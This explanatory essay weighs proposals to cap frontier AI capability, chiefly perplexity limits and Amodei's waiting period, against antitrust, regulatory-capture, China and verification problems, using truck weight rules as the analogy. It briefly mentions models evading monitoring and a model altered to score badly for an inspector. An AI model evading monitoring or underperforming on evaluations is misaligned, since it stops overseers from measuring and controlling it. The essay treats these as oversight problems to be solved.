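Pachocki had proposed using perplexity along with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a limit on perplexity would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. That seems right, at least for a limit used by itself.

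Amodei's plan also depends on measurement, because his waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and somebody has to decide which those are. If testing fails to identify a strong model, its developer won't have to wait.

### Perplexity compared with weight

A truck weighs nearly the same on anyone's scale, but a model's perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides words into pieces. Suppose one model treats "sandwich" as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits it into "sand" and "wich" and gives each piece 1/2. The whole word still gets 1/4, so the models predict it equally well, but the second has a perplexity of 2. Testers can correct for this by averaging over letters instead of pieces, but they would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

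For now, each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that people can therefore compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. Two carmakers would have the same problem if each published how fast its trucks were gaining weight but used a different unit of weight.

Even an agreed measure such as perplexity would leave things out, as weight does. A truck's weight doesn't reflect the height of its hood, which matters more to a pedestrian. Similarly, GPT-4.5 was the heavier model in this sense, but o3 was more capable. A carmaker has to remove steel to make a truck lighter, which does make it less dangerous to people in other cars, but a developer can worsen a model's perplexity without making the model any less dangerous.

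A weight limit also gives carmakers no particular reason to raise their hoods, but a perplexity limit gives developers a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning. Any limit on capability would probably need several measures at once, including some that developers can't see in advance.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture because it supports regulation. Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules he has since proposed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

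The critics have a point that fixed costs burden small developers more. If testing and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5 percent of it, and one with $200 million would spend 25 percent. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but a young company would lose the exemption just as it began to compete seriously with the leaders.

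Limits on capability, by contrast, hold back the leaders most, because they reach the shared ceiling first and have to stop there while everyone else catches up. A wait before using a much stronger model also sets back the company that has one more than its competitors. So the suspicion fits the testing rules better than the limits. Anthropic's motives don't determine whether either kind of rule would make people safer, but they are a good reason not to let Anthropic write the details.

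Without a law, developers might try to agree on limits among themselves. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and a promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

The car industry shows why antitrust enforcers are suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, an arrangement they had described as cooperation against smog. The carmakers settled without a trial. The commitment that carmakers completed in 2009 was easier to defend because regulators encouraged it, it made front ends safer, and it didn't stop anyone from selling trucks.

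A company can adopt a limit by itself, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as something each developer could do individually. Acting alone may reduce the legal risk, but the company could fall behind a rival that adopts no limit. A law avoids both problems for American companies.

The government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also agreed to develop safety standards, and Altman thinks a discussion of perplexity could help carry out the accord.

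### China and the problem of checking

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. In the invented example, a foreign company that was 180 days behind and never waited would catch up with the two American companies after 900 days, assuming its speed doesn't depend on theirs. But Chinese developers have learned from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too, though perhaps by less.

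Amodei would try to preserve the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centers, protecting trade secrets and stopping companies from training on the answers of American models. He argues that combining these measures with domestic regulation offers "the best of both worlds". If the measures fail, American companies will have less reason to accept a long wait.

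Months earlier, on July 28, more than 1,100 people at AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An employee who objects to the pace can resign, but the company will usually hire someone else, so employees face a version of the two drivers' problem. The signatures show that many people close to the work would accept a slower pace if others did too, but they don't commit any company to slowing down.

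Governments have made little progress on such an effort. In October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't show either country whether the other was keeping to a limit.

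Checking compliance would be hard even if both governments were willing. Satellites can spot a large data center, but it looks much the same from above whether its computers are training a model or answering customers. An inspector could measure a model's perplexity by watching it predict a secret text, without taking a copy of the model. But the inspector would have to know that the company had presented its strongest model and hadn't altered it to score badly. Evaluators with an employee's access might find out, but China and the United States are each unlikely to let the other's evaluators into their leading companies. Amodei mentions the difficulty of verifying compliance by authoritarian governments but has not solved it.

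### People outside the agreement

A successful limit on superintelligence would protect everyone from losing control of it, including people in countries that didn't sign the agreement. That is broader protection than the carmakers' commitment, which left out pedestrians. Altman and Brockman also write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They don't explain how people outside the industry would take part in that decision, so for now the developers would negotiate the limit without the other people it affects.

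Many harms come from models that would be well below any such limit. A model doesn't need superhuman ability to make sexual images of someone without their consent or to help a thief break into a hospital's old computers. Amodei's tests would cover the break-in because they include cybersecurity, but they focus on threats to national security and loss of control, so the images might need a separate rule.

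His plan gives outsiders some protection that a private agreement wouldn't. The government could block a model because of the risk to the public, even if customers wanted it. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents, but would share the most sensitive information only with evaluators or regulators. People outside the United States would have to rely on American officials to consider their safety too.

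Slower progress would also harm people who have no say in the decision. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a delay of a few months would make cures come too late for some patients, and a government that controlled the pace of progress would have to count those patients as well as the people it protected.
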